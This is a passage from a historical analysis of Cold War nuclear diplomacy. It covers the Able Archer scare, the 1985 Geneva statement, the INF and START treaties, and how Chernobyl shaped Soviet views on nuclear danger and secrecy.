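Most of the evidence for a Soviet panic comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain. He recalled urgent telegrams from Moscow on 8 or 9 November suggesting that the countdown to war might have begun. In 1990 a board advising the American president on intelligence concluded that the United States might have unintentionally put relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger".

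Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), argues from East German, Czechoslovak and Soviet records that the Able Archer scare is largely a myth. Nobody has found the telegrams, and later accounts mostly repeat Gordievsky. Much of the other evidence also points the other way:

- RYAN was still a research project, meant to produce a computer system for analysing intelligence. A month before the exercise, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence said the central decisions had yet to be made. The Soviet bloc did not settle its list of 292 indicators until 1986.
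- East German officers knew the script in advance and wrote that it did not reflect NATO's real view of the international situation.
- Some Soviet-bloc forces did go on alert, but the alert ended on 9 November, the day the exercise turned to nuclear weapons. Leaders who feared a disguised attack would have had most reason to stay ready at that point.
- The Politburo, the Soviet Union's top leadership body, met on 15 November and discussed only domestic matters.

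Miles also points to 26 September, when a Soviet satellite system falsely detected American missile launches. The officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, dismissed the alarm, and the General Staff accepted his judgement at once. They would hardly have been so calm if they had expected an attack.

His case has gaps, because the KGB's archives remain closed, the Soviet leader, Andropov, was governing from his sickbed, and retired Soviet officers may not want to admit that they panicked. Still, the records from the time are better evidence than one defector's memory. They are evidence against a panic over this exercise, but not against a wider fear of nuclear war. In June 1983, Andropov had told the former American ambassador Averell Harriman that their countries had a "common foe" in the threat of war, which might come through miscalculation.

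### Reagan's change of tone

Beth Fischer, in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997), argues that American policy changed in ten weeks. On 31 October 1983 Kenneth Dam, the deputy secretary of state, warned against hoping for quick breakthroughs with the Soviet Union, which he considered the most immediate threat to American security. On 16 January 1984 Reagan spoke of the superpowers' "common interests," above all peace, and of "dangerous misunderstandings" between them. Gorbachev was not yet in office, so he cannot have caused the change. Fischer considers the approaching election and the influence of Reagan's advisers as explanations, but concludes that Reagan himself had changed his mind.

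According to American Foreign Relations' *Cold War Termination*, she credits the loss of the airliner, Able Archer and *The Day After*, a television film about a Soviet nuclear attack on Kansas. About 100 million people watched the film on 20 November. Reagan had seen it in October and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed."

Reagan's diary entry for 18 November is more useful, because he wrote it in private before the policy changed. He thought the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that his government ought to tell them nobody intended to attack them. That same day, according to the National Security Archive, he discussed a secret channel to Moscow with George Shultz, his secretary of state. The next morning a dozen senior officials met to consider reopening talks. Reagan's speech in January included the message he had proposed in the diary.

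The entry does not mention Able Archer, and it is unclear how much he knew about the exercise by then. Slate's *Apocalypse Averted* (2021) reports that British intelligence shared Gordievsky's material with Washington, but that senior CIA officials dismissed the scare as propaganda for more than a year.

Reagan had also begun seeking talks before that autumn. In February 1983 Shultz brought the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, to see him, despite resistance from the National Security Council staff. They talked for two hours, partly about a group of Pentecostal Christians who had been living in the American embassy in Moscow for five years and wanted to emigrate. The Soviet government let them leave over the following months, and Reagan kept his promise not to boast about it. *Ronald Reagan and the Cold War* (2018) finds that the directives Reagan signed in 1982 and 1983 already included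 negotiation.

Kiron Skinner goes further in the Hoover Institution's *Reagan's Plan*, a review of Fischer's book, arguing that Reagan had always meant to negotiate from strength and that in January 1984 he thought he had enough of it. His speech that month did begin with the recovery of American defences. Even people who saw him daily found it hard to know what he thought. Colin Powell, his last national security adviser, admitted he could not tell whether Reagan agreed with him.

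The diary fits a more limited version of Fischer's argument. Reagan already hated nuclear weapons and was willing to talk, but in late 1983 he came to believe that Soviet leaders were truly afraid of him. This matters to the fear explanation because it requires each side to know what the other fears. Reagan's new belief did not produce an agreement at the time. Soviet negotiators had walked out of the missile talks in November 1983, when the new American missiles arrived, and talks resumed only in 1985.

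### The sentence before Geneva

Reagan first used the best-known sentence from the 1985 Geneva summit in 1982, in answer to critics at home. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Protracted Nuclear War* (2008) describes how officials in his new administration discussed ways to fight and survive a long nuclear war. One of them, Thomas K. Jones, said that with enough shovels to dig shelters, "everybody's going to make it." After a public outcry, Reagan said in a radio address on 17 April that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought."

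Reagan told people protesting against nuclear war that he was with them. But most of the address, which the Reagan Library reproduces, argued for modernising American forces and against a nuclear freeze, a popular proposal to stop both sides from adding weapons. Less than five weeks later he signed a directive to develop "a capability to sustain protracted nuclear conflict." He could defend both positions by arguing that Moscow was less likely to start a war if it knew the United States could keep fighting, so the sentence was no obstacle to a buildup.

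Reagan repeated his statement that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought to the Japanese parliament on 11 November 1983, the last day of Able Archer. In *The Canonical Affirmation* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019), Michael Krepon mistakes this speech for the first use of the statement and concedes that it "didn't change anything." In his January 1984 State of the Union address, Reagan addressed the statement to the Soviet people and asked whether it would be better to do away with nuclear weapons entirely.

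Gorbachev held a similar view before he met Reagan. In his first letter to him, on 24 March 1985, he wrote that their countries had a common interest in preventing a nuclear war, which would be catastrophic for both.

### What each side wanted at Geneva

Reagan and Gorbachev met from 19 to 21 November 1985 without a draft final statement, because the Americans had objected to preparing one. Summaries of the records that the National Security Archive (2005) published show that Gorbachev wanted Reagan to recommit to SALT II and to the traditional reading of the ABM Treaty, which would in effect have ended SDI. Reagan wanted to convince Gorbachev that SDI was defensive, and to discuss human rights and Soviet activity in countries such as Afghanistan.

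Reagan and Gorbachev spent much of their time on SDI, Reagan's planned missile shield. Reagan promised that the United States would never use it for a first strike. Gorbachev replied that if the United States built it, there would be no reduction in strategic weapons, and the Soviet Union would respond with something simpler and more effective. At dinner on the first evening, Reagan remarked that news of an alien attack would unite all the peoples of the world. He was describing the theory that a common danger produces cooperation, but SDI was the main obstacle to an agreement.

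The final text, which the Reagan Library also holds, put the sentence about nuclear war first among its points on security. The two leaders also agreed:

- to prevent any war between them, conventional or nuclear, and not to seek military superiority;
- to speed up the nuclear and space talks, looking for early progress on 50 percent cuts in nuclear arms, "appropriately applied," and on an interim agreement on intermediate-range missiles;
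- to work out effective verification during those negotiations;
- to have experts study centers for reducing nuclear risk;
- to pursue a verifiable ban on chemical weapons, and to hold regular meetings between ministers.

The 1985 Geneva statement endorsed the principle of 50 percent reductions in US and Soviet nuclear arms, "appropriately applied." That phrase left unresolved which weapons would count toward the 50 percent, because the two governments disagreed. They also agreed to smaller projects, including consulates in New York and Kiev and joint research on fusion power.

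Gorbachev had failed to stop SDI, so he had reason to emphasize the sentence at home, and he played down the argument over space weapons. Translations in the Joint Publications Research Service's *Worldwide Report* (1985) show that on 27 November the Supreme Soviet, the Soviet legislature, called the shared understanding "extremely important". At the same session, Politburo member Volodymyr Shcherbytsky promised that the country would use all its potential to preserve parity if the United States continued with space weapons.

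### From Reykjavik to START

At Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October 1986, less than six months after the Chernobyl accident, the two leaders came much closer to agreement. They settled on the limits for missiles, bombers and warheads that START I later adopted. They also agreed to remove intermediate-range missiles from Europe and to limit each side to 100 warheads on such missiles elsewhere. Gorbachev made all of this depend on confining SDI research to the laboratory for ten years, and Reagan refused.

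Reagan and Gorbachev had both said in Geneva in 1985 that a nuclear war must never be fought, and both seem to have meant it. They failed to reach a deal the next year because Reagan thought missile defence would make the world safer, while Gorbachev thought it would make the Soviet Union less safe.

In February 1987 Gorbachev offered a separate agreement on intermediate-range missiles, without any condition on SDI, and that July he agreed to eliminate them worldwide. The result was close to Reagan's November 1981 offer to cancel the planned American missiles if Moscow dismantled its SS-20s, SS-4s and SS-5s. Gorbachev may have dropped the condition because Velikhov and other advisers had persuaded him that cheap countermeasures could defeat SDI.

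By then verification was a problem for Washington too. The United States had demanded inspections at short notice almost anywhere. When Moscow showed that it might accept, American agencies and companies realised that Soviet inspectors could visit them as well, and Washington reduced its demands. Vaynman describes a meeting in Miami on 10 September 1987 at which Reagan's advisers ranked the level of verification first among the unsettled questions. The following February, Shultz warned colleagues that they would have to weigh the inspections they wanted in a strategic arms treaty against exposing their own secrets. This is the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe, but now the two sides could find terms they could both accept.

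| Treaty | Numbers | Inspections | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF, 1987 | Destruction of 1,846 Soviet and 846 American missiles | Up to 20 short-notice visits a year at first, later 10; resident inspectors at one missile plant in each country | United States withdrew in 2019 |
| START I, 1991 | 6,000 counted warheads each, from about 10,300 Soviet and 10,600 American | Twelve kinds of inspection, resident monitors and exchange of missile test data | Expired in 2009 |
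| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed warheads each | Up to 18 visits a year | Expired in 2026 |

The INF Treaty required the Soviet Union to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States. START I cut the warheads it counted by a little over 40 percent on each side. It also halved the Soviet force of heavy SS-18 missiles, from 308 to 154, which had most alarmed Americans who worried about a "window of vulnerability." The treaty's counting rules treated many bombers as carrying fewer weapons than they could, so each side could have more warheads than the limit of 6,000.

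### Whether the statement caused anything

The European Leadership Network's *A nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought* claims that the statement "paved the way" for the treaties. To support this, historians would need to find something that one of the governments did differently because of the statement. The treaties' main terms do not qualify, because they were proposed before the summit. Reagan had proposed eliminating intermediate-range missiles four years earlier, and both governments had already proposed deep strategic cuts. They had also agreed in January 1985 to resume negotiations.

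The rest of the Geneva statement allows a rough comparison. Several of its promises led to concrete results, including the risk reduction centers and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. In each case officials had a specific task and a forum for it. The promise not to seek military superiority came just after the sentence on nuclear war and was equally solemn, but the two governments never defined superiority or set up talks about it. Within a week Shcherbytsky accused Washington of breaking the promise.

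The sentence more likely recorded a view both men already held. Anatoly Chernyaev, who helped to draft Soviet positions for the summit and later became Gorbachev's foreign policy adviser, still sensed a turning point. He wrote in his diary on 24 November that the military balance had not changed, but that the leaders now understood that nobody would start a nuclear war. The entry is good private evidence that the summit reassured someone in Moscow, though Chernyaev had heard about the summit second-hand.

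Each leader also learned something about the other at the summit. The National Security Archive concludes that Gorbachev realised Reagan's attachment to SDI came from a hatred of nuclear war, not from the arms industry. In a December letter to Gorbachev, Reagan said he had been struck by Gorbachev's belief that SDI might be meant for a first strike. They learned this from hours of argument and probably would have learned it without a joint statement.

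Independently of the Geneva statement, Gorbachev had his own reasons to want arms cuts. A CIA assessment from September 1985 described a dire Soviet economy and expected him to spend less on defence. The Washington Examiner's *Reagan's Victory?* discusses the work of the historian Vladislav Zubok, who thinks that Gorbachev mainly wanted to stop the arms race as American power grew, and that even the old Soviet leadership considered this essential by 1984. Gorbachev had also adopted the Western European idea of common security, which the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Reagan and Gorbachev* (2018) explains as the view that rivals can be secure only by cooperating.

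Economic weakness explains Gorbachev's desire for a deal better than it explains the terms he accepted, since missiles already in the field cost little to keep. His belief that he could give up more than the Americans without endangering the Soviet Union seems to have mattered more to the terms, and that belief may have come partly from fear of nuclear war.

On the American side, Lawrence Wittner credits protest in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*. He interviewed officials from the period and found that they had listened to critics of the arms race. Reagan also began using the sentence in answer to those critics, which supports Wittner's view. But protest was strong in 1982 and 1983, when there was no agreement, so it can explain the timing of the treaty only together with the change in Moscow.

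The evidence supports, at most, the claim that the statement helped Gorbachev politically. It let him present a summit that had failed on SDI as progress toward peace, which may have made his later concessions easier to defend. This case would be much stronger if Politburo minutes showed him or his critics citing the statement in the debates of 1986 and 1987.

### The sentence after the Cold War

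Presidents Biden and Putin reaffirmed the sentence in Geneva in June 2021, and Putin and Xi Jinping did so soon afterwards, but France and Britain did not join them. The arms control researcher Oliver Meier reported that year that French and British officials privately objected that the sentence would make their nuclear threats less credible, or that it would be meaningless because nobody could trust China and Russia. He attributed the first objection to the small size of the French and British arsenals, which leaves both countries dependent on convincing an enemy that they would escalate.

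On 3 January 2022 the leaders of the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain eventually gave way and jointly issued the Geneva sentence, that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", for the first time. The European Leadership Network, a group of former officials and experts that had campaigned for this, presented it as an opening for practical steps. Seven weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine, and within days Putin ordered his nuclear forces onto higher alert. The threat was useful because Western leaders feared nuclear war, as Soviet leaders had when Kissinger raised the American alert in 1973, and Putin could make it without believing that he could win such a war.

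Signing the sentence is weak evidence of peaceful intent, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a government thinks there is an even chance that its rival is peaceful. A peaceful leader would sign 90 percent of the time and an aggressive one 80 percent, because signing has almost no drawbacks for either. A signature then raises the government's estimate from 50 percent to only 53. Now suppose a peaceful leader would agree to destroy a whole class of missiles under inspection half the time, and an aggressive one 5 percent of the time. Agreement raises the estimate from 50 percent to 91. French and British reluctance suggests that signing had some drawbacks for them, so their signatures may have been slightly stronger evidence.

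New START was the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces. The two governments extended it for five years in early 2021, a few months before they reaffirmed the Geneva statement. Inspections had stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but the two governments reached no formal agreement, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Neither government has disowned the Geneva statement, but no treaty now caps their nuclear forces or gives either side the right to inspect the other's missiles.

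## How Chernobyl affected Soviet leaders' view of nuclear danger and secrecy

Early on 26 April 1986, five months after the Geneva summit, staff at the Chernobyl power station in northern Ukraine lost control of a reactor during a test. It exploded and spread radioactive material over much of Europe. After a war scare, it is often hard to tell whether leaders fear the war or the enemy. Chernobyl avoids some of that difficulty because no enemy caused it. Gorbachev and some of his colleagues later said that the accident had changed how they saw nuclear danger, but he had proposed abolishing nuclear weapons three months before it happened.

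### What the leaders knew and what they announced

The first reports to Moscow were badly wrong. According to the National Security Archive's *Top Secret Chernobyl* (2019), the energy ministry reported on 26 April that the fire was out, the core was cooling and nobody needed to leave the nearby town of Pripyat. Within about a day the leaders knew enough to order the town's evacuation. On 28 April Vladimir Dolgikh, the party secretary responsible for energy, said an explosion had torn the lid off the reactor, but that the staff had been following regulations (National Security Archive, *Extraordinary Session of the CC CPSU Politburo*, 1986). The next day he called the situation "catastrophic," according to a diary entry in Vorotnikov's *April 29, 1986 Politburo Session Notes* (1986).

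The Soviet public heard nothing until the evening of 28 April, after Sweden had detected the radiation. The announcement, which RFE/RL quotes, said a reactor had been damaged and the government had set up a commission. Gorbachev did not speak publicly about the accident until 14 May, eighteen days after it happened.

Gorbachev (2006) denied that the Politburo had concealed anything, writing that it "simply had no information for a day and a half." The misleading early reports partly support him. But the leaders ordered the evacuation before they told the public anything, and they kept secrets long after they understood what had happened. On 12 May a secret protocol recorded 10,198 people in hospital for examination or treatment, 345 of them with signs of radiation sickness. Two days later Gorbachev told television viewers about 299 patients with radiation sickness but did not mention the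 thousands of others in hospital. By then the health ministry had raised the permitted radiation exposure tenfold.

The cleanup cost the state budget 3 billion roubles in the first month, according to Zubok's *Gorbachev and the Chernobyl Disaster*. In early 1989, the prime minister, Nikolai Ryzhkov, estimated the cost at about 8 billion. Gorbachev later rejected the suggestion that he ended the arms race because he could not pay for both weapons and the cleanup.

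### Comparing a reactor with a war

On 5 June 1986 Gorbachev told the Politburo that after one or two more such accidents "we would get it worse than from a total nuclear war." Chernyaev (1986) recorded the remark at the time in *CC CPSU Politburo Session, June 5, 1986*. It cannot be literally true, because the Politburo had counted 28 dead by April 1987, whereas a nuclear war would have killed many millions. Gorbachev was demanding that ministers take reactor safety seriously, and he went on to talk about lost production and the cost of the work at the site. The National Security Archive takes the remark as a sign that he was connecting Chernobyl with nuclear weapons. It is at least as plausible that he was trying to frighten officials with the worst thing he could think of.

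Others made similar comparisons on 3 July. Chernyaev, Medvedev and Shakhnazarov's *Политбюро, 28 апреля 1986 года* (2008), a collection of notes by Gorbachev's aides, reports that Andrei Gromyko, by then head of state, likened the consequences for the population to a small or medium-sized war. Sergei Sokolov, the defence minister, compared the accident to a weapon of mass destruction. He added that inspectors had found radiation problems on submarines and poor storage of nuclear munitions. This worry about accidents with Soviet weapons gave him no obvious reason to want fewer of them.

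Most of that meeting was about who had approved a dangerous reactor and whether to close others like it. Nobody in the notes proposes changing arms policy. This is weak evidence, because Gorbachev's own foundation published the collection and it covers only discussions of Chernobyl.

In a televised speech, Gorbachev said the Chernobyl accident "showed again what an abyss will open if nuclear war befalls mankind," as quoted in the Christian Science Monitor's *Soviet extends test ban. Cites Chernobyl as ominous warning*. He also said that existing arsenals held thousands of far worse disasters, according to the full text, *Выступление М.С.Горбачева по советскому телевидению* (Gorbachev, 1986). In the same speech, he said the accident had strengthened the leadership's belief that the foreign policy it had adopted in February was right. A politician might well say this even if he had changed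 his mind, but the speech itself is no evidence that Gorbachev had.

The accident became a Cold War dispute even though no enemy had caused it. In the same speech, Gorbachev accused American and West German leaders of using it to justify the arms race and to obstruct talks with Moscow.

Gorbachev and his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, made the strongest statements about Chernobyl later, when both had reason to present their policy as a moral awakening. In 2006 Gorbachev wrote that the accident "opened my eyes like nothing else," and that a single SS-18 missile could contain a hundred Chernobyls. Shevardnadze said it "tore the blindfold from our eyes," according to Zubok's *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning*.

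A private conversation from 1986 suggests a more specific effect. Zubok quotes Gorbachev telling Richard Nixon, who was visiting Moscow, that a weaker country could set off all its nuclear weapons on its own soil, which would be suicide for that country and "a slow killing for the adversary." Fallout from Chernobyl had just crossed Europe and may well have prompted the argument. However, Chernyaev published the conversation only in 1993, and nuclear winter research could have suggested a similar idea.

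The Soviet military had less to learn about radiation from Chernobyl, because its General Staff had already studied nuclear war in Europe. Savranskaya and Blanton describe these studies, from 1968 and 1972, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*. Official doctrine called for troops to advance 150 kilometres a day, but the studies found that they could not manage even 50 and that most would die of radiation poisoning. Chernobyl could still make the danger more vivid to officers who knew this work.

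### The plan of January 1986

On 15 January 1986 Gorbachev proposed that all countries give up nuclear weapons by the year 2000, in three stages:

1. Over five to eight years, the United States and the Soviet Union would halve their strategic weapons and remove their medium-range missiles from Europe.
2. From 1990, Britain, France and China would freeze their arsenals, and all the nuclear powers would eliminate short-range weapons and stop testing.
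3. From 1995, they would destroy whatever remained.

The plan also required a ban on space weapons, which Reagan was unlikely to accept because of SDI.

Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, later described its origins in a memoir he wrote with the diplomat Georgy Kornienko. His staff began work in spring 1985 and had a draft by midsummer, nearly a year before the accident. According to Savranskaya and Blanton, the drafters thought the Americans would almost certainly refuse, which would help Soviet propaganda. If the Americans accepted, the Soviet Union would keep its advantage in conventional forces.

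Gorbachev seems to have taken the plan more seriously than the people who wrote it. Chernyaev wrote in his diary on 18 January that Gorbachev had "really decided to end the arms race at all costs," because it was exhausting the country and nobody would attack the Soviet Union even if it disarmed completely. The entry is valuable because it predates Chernobyl. It attributes the policy partly to economics and partly to a declining fear of attack.

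Zubok still sees a change after the accident. He argues that Gorbachev at first treated disarmament as a way to improve relations with the West and make room for reform at home, and after Chernobyl came to see it as part of remaking the whole international order. He also says that the accident led Soviet leaders to see disarmament as a moral duty for the first time. The January plan shows that Gorbachev did not need Chernobyl to make abolition his declared aim, but the accident could still have given him a new reason to want it.

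### The halt to nuclear tests

The Soviet halt to nuclear testing is the best candidate for a decision that Chernobyl changed. The Soviet Union stopped testing on 6 August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same, but the Reagan administration refused. By March 1986 Soviet leaders were preparing to resume testing. The Gorbachev Foundation's *УЗКОЕ СОВЕЩАНИЕ У М.С. ГОРБАЧЕВА ПО ПОВОДУ ВЫХОДА ИЗ МОРАТОРИЯ* (1986) records Gorbachev telling colleagues at a small meeting on 24 March that the Americans were forcing them to end the halt. They would announce this on television but delay the first explosion to give Washington one more chance.

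The accident came a month later. On 14 May Gorbachev extended the halt in testing to 6 August, the anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and offered to meet Reagan there or in a European capital to agree on a test ban. In August he extended it again, to 1 January 1987, and it ended that February after about eighteen months.

Without Chernobyl, Soviet tests would probably have resumed in 1986, but the leaders may have extended the halt in testing for reasons other than a greater fear of nuclear war. Testing nuclear weapons while fallout was still on the news would have been embarrassing, and would have wasted the goodwill that Gorbachev had listed in March among the benefits of the halt. Zubok cites the political scientist Matthew Evangelista, who gives disarmament campaigners in several countries much of the credit for the repeated extensions.

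The August extension is somewhat better evidence of conviction, because Gorbachev seems to have faced criticism for it. According to an American analysis held by the Reagan Library, citizens had written to him worried that the halt endangered the country, and he twice assured television viewers that it did not. The day after his August speech, the party summoned media and propaganda officials to an unusual meeting, from which the analysts inferred that the decision "may have been controversial."

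### Secrecy

The Politburo records contain much clearer evidence that Gorbachev's attitude to secrecy changed. On 20 June he warned soldiers and scientists not to use secrecy as a pretext for hiding problems from the government. On 3 July he complained that experts had insisted for thirty years that reactors were safe and had expected to be treated like gods by politicians.

Gorbachev also asked that day why Moscow had first heard about the radioactive cloud from the Swedes. Yuri Izrael, who ran the state weather and environment agency, answered that the agency had reported to the Ukrainian government on the first morning. Nikolai Slyunkov, the party leader in neighbouring Belarus, said his republic had not received the information, according to the National Security Archive's *CC CPSU Politburo Session July 3 1986* (1986). Secrecy had kept Soviet officials from learning about radiation that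 foreigners could measure.

Gorbachev concluded that the government should tell other countries everything, partly because the West already knew most of it. By October he could see a benefit, and told the Politburo that Chernobyl had stopped being an active theme in anti-Soviet propaganda since a meeting at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

This openness was selective. In August, while Soviet scientists were preparing to explain the accident abroad, officials secretly recommended mixing contaminated meat with ten times as much normal meat and distributing it as widely as possible around the country. Gorbachev had learned that secrecy could hurt the leadership, but his government still hid dangers from its own citizens.

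The new attitude matters to the inspection trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe, because a leader who values secrecy less will accept closer inspection, even if he trusts his rival no more than before.

### Three steps toward openness

The first result was a convention on notification of nuclear accidents. Gorbachev proposed a warning system in his May address, and the White House said the same day that his safety proposals deserved "the most serious consideration" (Reagan Library, 1986). Western leaders had already called for better sharing of information through the IAEA. Governments adopted the convention in Vienna on 26 September. It requires a country to report promptly any reactor accident that could spread significant radiation abroad, which Moscow had failed to do in April, but reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary. Chernobyl explains this agreement about as well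 as the Cuban crisis explains the hotline, because the convention addressed a failure that everyone had just seen and required little of its signatories.

That same month the Soviet Union accepted on-site inspections at a conference in Stockholm, where 35 countries had been negotiating since 1984 on reducing the risk of surprise attack in Europe. Inspectors could visit military exercises and troop movements, and each country had to accept up to three inspections a year. Zubok attributes the Soviet decision to Gorbachev's determination to achieve a breakthrough after Chernobyl, and considers it essential preparation for the inspections in the 1987 missile treaty. Zubok's evidence for the link to Chernobyl is mostly timing. Gorbachev had said in January that verification would be no obstacle to a test ban if the Americans stopped testing too, so he had accepted the principle of verification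 before the accident.

The third step, joint seismic monitoring, began earlier. Von Hippel recalls that Evgeny Velikhov, one of Gorbachev's scientific advisers, suggested in October 1985 that a private group could check whether the Soviet Union had really stopped testing. In July 1986 a team from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental organisation, set up the first of three seismic stations near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. The risk to Soviet secrets was fairly small because there were no tests to record.

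Many Politburo members still objected to admitting Americans without getting something in return. When Gorbachev asked whether the project should continue, Velikhov replied, "Sorry boss, they are already here!" The story relies on Velikhov's account, but if it is accurate, the leadership as a whole had not accepted openness three months after the accident.

### Aims and resistance

Chernobyl probably did more to weaken resistance to Gorbachev's policy than to change its aims. It gave him a good argument against the people who had most to gain from secrecy. He blamed the elderly heads of the nuclear industry, Anatoly Aleksandrov and Yefim Slavsky, who owed their standing to building the country's nuclear power. Zubok thinks Gorbachev treated them unfairly, but attacking them undermined the heroic image of Soviet nuclear achievement.

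The armed forces were harder to persuade. Akhromeyev ran the military cleanup, to which the army had sent 22,500 conscripts by the end of 1986, according to the National Security Archive. Few people in Moscow saw the effects of radiation so closely. Yet that year he and other commanders resisted on-site inspections and the elimination of the SS-20 missiles, and gave way only under pressure from the political leaders. In May 1987 a West German amateur pilot, Mathias Rust, flew a light aircraft through Soviet air defences and landed beside Red Square. Gorbachev used the embarrassment to replace Sokolov and remove many officers, which he would have had less need to do if Chernobyl had already persuaded the generals.

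There is no sign of a comparable change in Washington. Jack Matlock, the White House specialist on the Soviet Union, called Moscow's handling of the accident a "PR fiasco." He advised against exploiting it too openly but thought there were ways to "capitalize on this indirectly." The Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1* (1986) reported that when Gorbachev extended the test halt in August, the State Department said joining it was "not in our security interests." The accident made Moscow more willing to let foreigners check what it was doing, but it did not persuade the Americans to stop testing.

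## When fear led to restraint and when it led to buildup

Chernobyl seems to have affected Soviet testing policy but not American policy, and the Cuban crisis contributed to both restraint and buildup. The table therefore compares particular measures rather than whole episodes, with three rows for Cuba.

The entries on cost and on whether both sides shared a fear are judgements that others might make differently. "Newest leader" refers to the most recent change of leader in either country.

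| Episode | What leaders feared | Shared? | Balance of forces | Cost of the limit | How to check it | Newest leader | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic control plan, 1946 | Atomic war and the rival | Doubtful | American monopoly | Very high for both | Foreign inspectors, not accepted | Truman, 1945 | Buildup |
| Soviet atomic test, 1949–50 | The rival | Each feared the other | US far ahead | High (no hydrogen bomb) | No agreed method | Truman, 1945 | Buildup |
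| Sputnik, 1957 | The rival's missiles | Mainly Washington | US far ahead | High | No agreed method | Khrushchev, 1953 | Buildup |
| Cuba: the hotline, 1963 | War by mistake | Yes | US far ahead | Very low | Either side could test the line | Kennedy, 1961 | Safety measure |
| Cuba: the test ban, 1963 | Fallout, war, more nuclear states | Partly | US far ahead | Modest | Each side's own instruments | Kennedy, 1961 | Limit on testing |
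| Cuba: Soviet missiles, after 1962 | Being helpless in the next crisis | Only Moscow | US far ahead | High (lasting inferiority) | Inspectors, refused | Brezhnev, 1964 | Buildup |
| Accident agreements, 1971–73 | War by mistake | Yes | Near parity | Low | Mostly visible conduct | Nixon, 1969 | Safety measures |
| SALT I and ABM Treaty, 1972 | Costs, the rival's next weapons, war | Partly | Near parity in missiles | Modest | Satellites | Nixon, 1969 | Limits, but more warheads |
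| Window of vulnerability, 1976–80 | The rival's accurate missiles | Mainly Washington | Near parity | High, to critics of SALT II | Satellites | Carter, 1977 | Buildup in quality |
| SDI, 1983 | War (Reagan), a first strike (Moscow) | Different fears | Near parity | High (no shield) | Never settled | Andropov, 1982 | Buildup, mostly research |
| Nuclear winter, 1983–86 | Effects of any large war | Among scientists; leaders uncertain | Near parity | Very high (cuts of 90 percent) | Not negotiated | Gorbachev, 1985 | No traceable limit |
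| Chernobyl, 1986 | Radiation and accidents | Mainly Moscow | Near parity | Moderate | Seismic stations | Gorbachev, 1985 | Soviet test halt extended |
| INF and START I, 1987–91 | War, and the rival's missiles | Largely | Near parity | Modest, higher for Moscow | Inspectors and satellites | Bush, 1989 | Reductions |

### Which conditions recur

Five of the cases in the table ended in agreements on nuclear forces: the hotline, the test ban, the accident agreements, the treaties of 1972, and the treaties of 1987 and 1991. In all five, each side gave up little compared with what it kept, and both accepted how the limit would be checked. In the six cases that ended in buildup, at least one side thought a limit would require it to give up a great deal.

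An acceptable way to check compliance was not enough by itself to produce restraint. Satellites could have monitored SALT II much as they monitored SALT I, but SALT II never entered into force and the United States went ahead with the MX missile.

Parity is a poor guide to whether fear led to agreement or buildup. Forces were roughly equal in three of the five agreements and two of the six buildups, and the United States was far ahead when it agreed to the hotline and the test ban. A change of leader is no better a guide. Gorbachev took office before the missile treaties, but Truman, Brezhnev and Andropov were all fairly new during the buildups in their rows of the table. Vaynman's finding is an average over two centuries, so it could still hold despite these cases.

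In the two rows on war by mistake, both governments clearly feared the same event, and safety measures followed in both cases. The pattern is weaker for limits on weapons. SALT did not follow a recent scare, and in 1983 Reagan's fear of nuclear war led him to propose a missile shield. Shared fear seems to have been enough for measures that required little sacrifice. For measures that required more, something also had to reduce the sacrifice or change a leader's opinion of it.

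The missile treaties are the best example of a changed opinion. Soviet commanders resisted giving up the SS-20, but Gorbachev believed the country could manage with fewer missiles. If fear of nuclear war contributed to that belief, it did so by making a limit look like a smaller sacrifice, so fear and the size of the sacrifice are not really competing explanations.

Restraint and buildup went together in cases other than Cuba. SALT I capped launchers while both countries put more warheads on each missile, and the pause in nuclear testing began in 1958, a year after Sputnik alarmed Washington. The two outcomes often reflected different people's fears. Khrushchev could want a faster link to the White House while his officials wanted never to back down again, and he could pursue both aims. Sometimes buildup helped secure restraint, as when Kennedy promised the Joint Chiefs a large programme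 of underground tests in return for their support for the test ban.

### Leaders who expected nuclear war

Evidence from other countries helps separate the effects of fear from the superpowers' particular circumstances. *Fear and Learning in Tehran* (Cohen 2015) compares what three leaders did before and after a moment when they expected nuclear war: Khrushchev in 1962, Mao during China's border conflict with the Soviet Union in 1969, and Pakistani president Pervez Musharraf when India threatened to invade in 2002.

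In Cohen's account, a leader who wants to change his region tries nuclear threats soon after acquiring the weapons. Khrushchev's son recalled his father learning that the "mere mention of nuclear-armed missiles had a powerful effect." The risks grow until a crisis makes the leader expect destruction within hours or days. Afterwards he avoids any policy that might bring him back to that point. General knowledge about nuclear weapons does not have the same effect.

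The three leaders' behaviour broadly fits. Khrushchev stopped issuing ultimatums over Berlin and did not try to put missiles back in Cuba. "Of course I was scared," he said in December 1962. In October 1969 Chinese leaders left Beijing because they feared that a plane bringing Soviet negotiators might be cover for an attack. They then agreed to measures to prevent further clashes, and Cohen finds no Chinese use of force against Soviet or Russian positions since. Musharraf turned to secret diplomacy over Kashmir. Deaths there had risen from 30 in 1988 to more than 4,500 by 2001, and by 2012 they had fallen almost to their pre-1990 level.

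Cohen adds, based on laboratory experiments, that fear makes people cautious only if they think they have some control over the danger. A leader who thinks he has no control sees little point in caution, and fear also does little to restrain one who thinks he has complete control. Cohen therefore warns against trying to frighten a nuclear-armed Iran by threatening to overthrow its government, because its leader might conclude that he had lost control and use the weapons.

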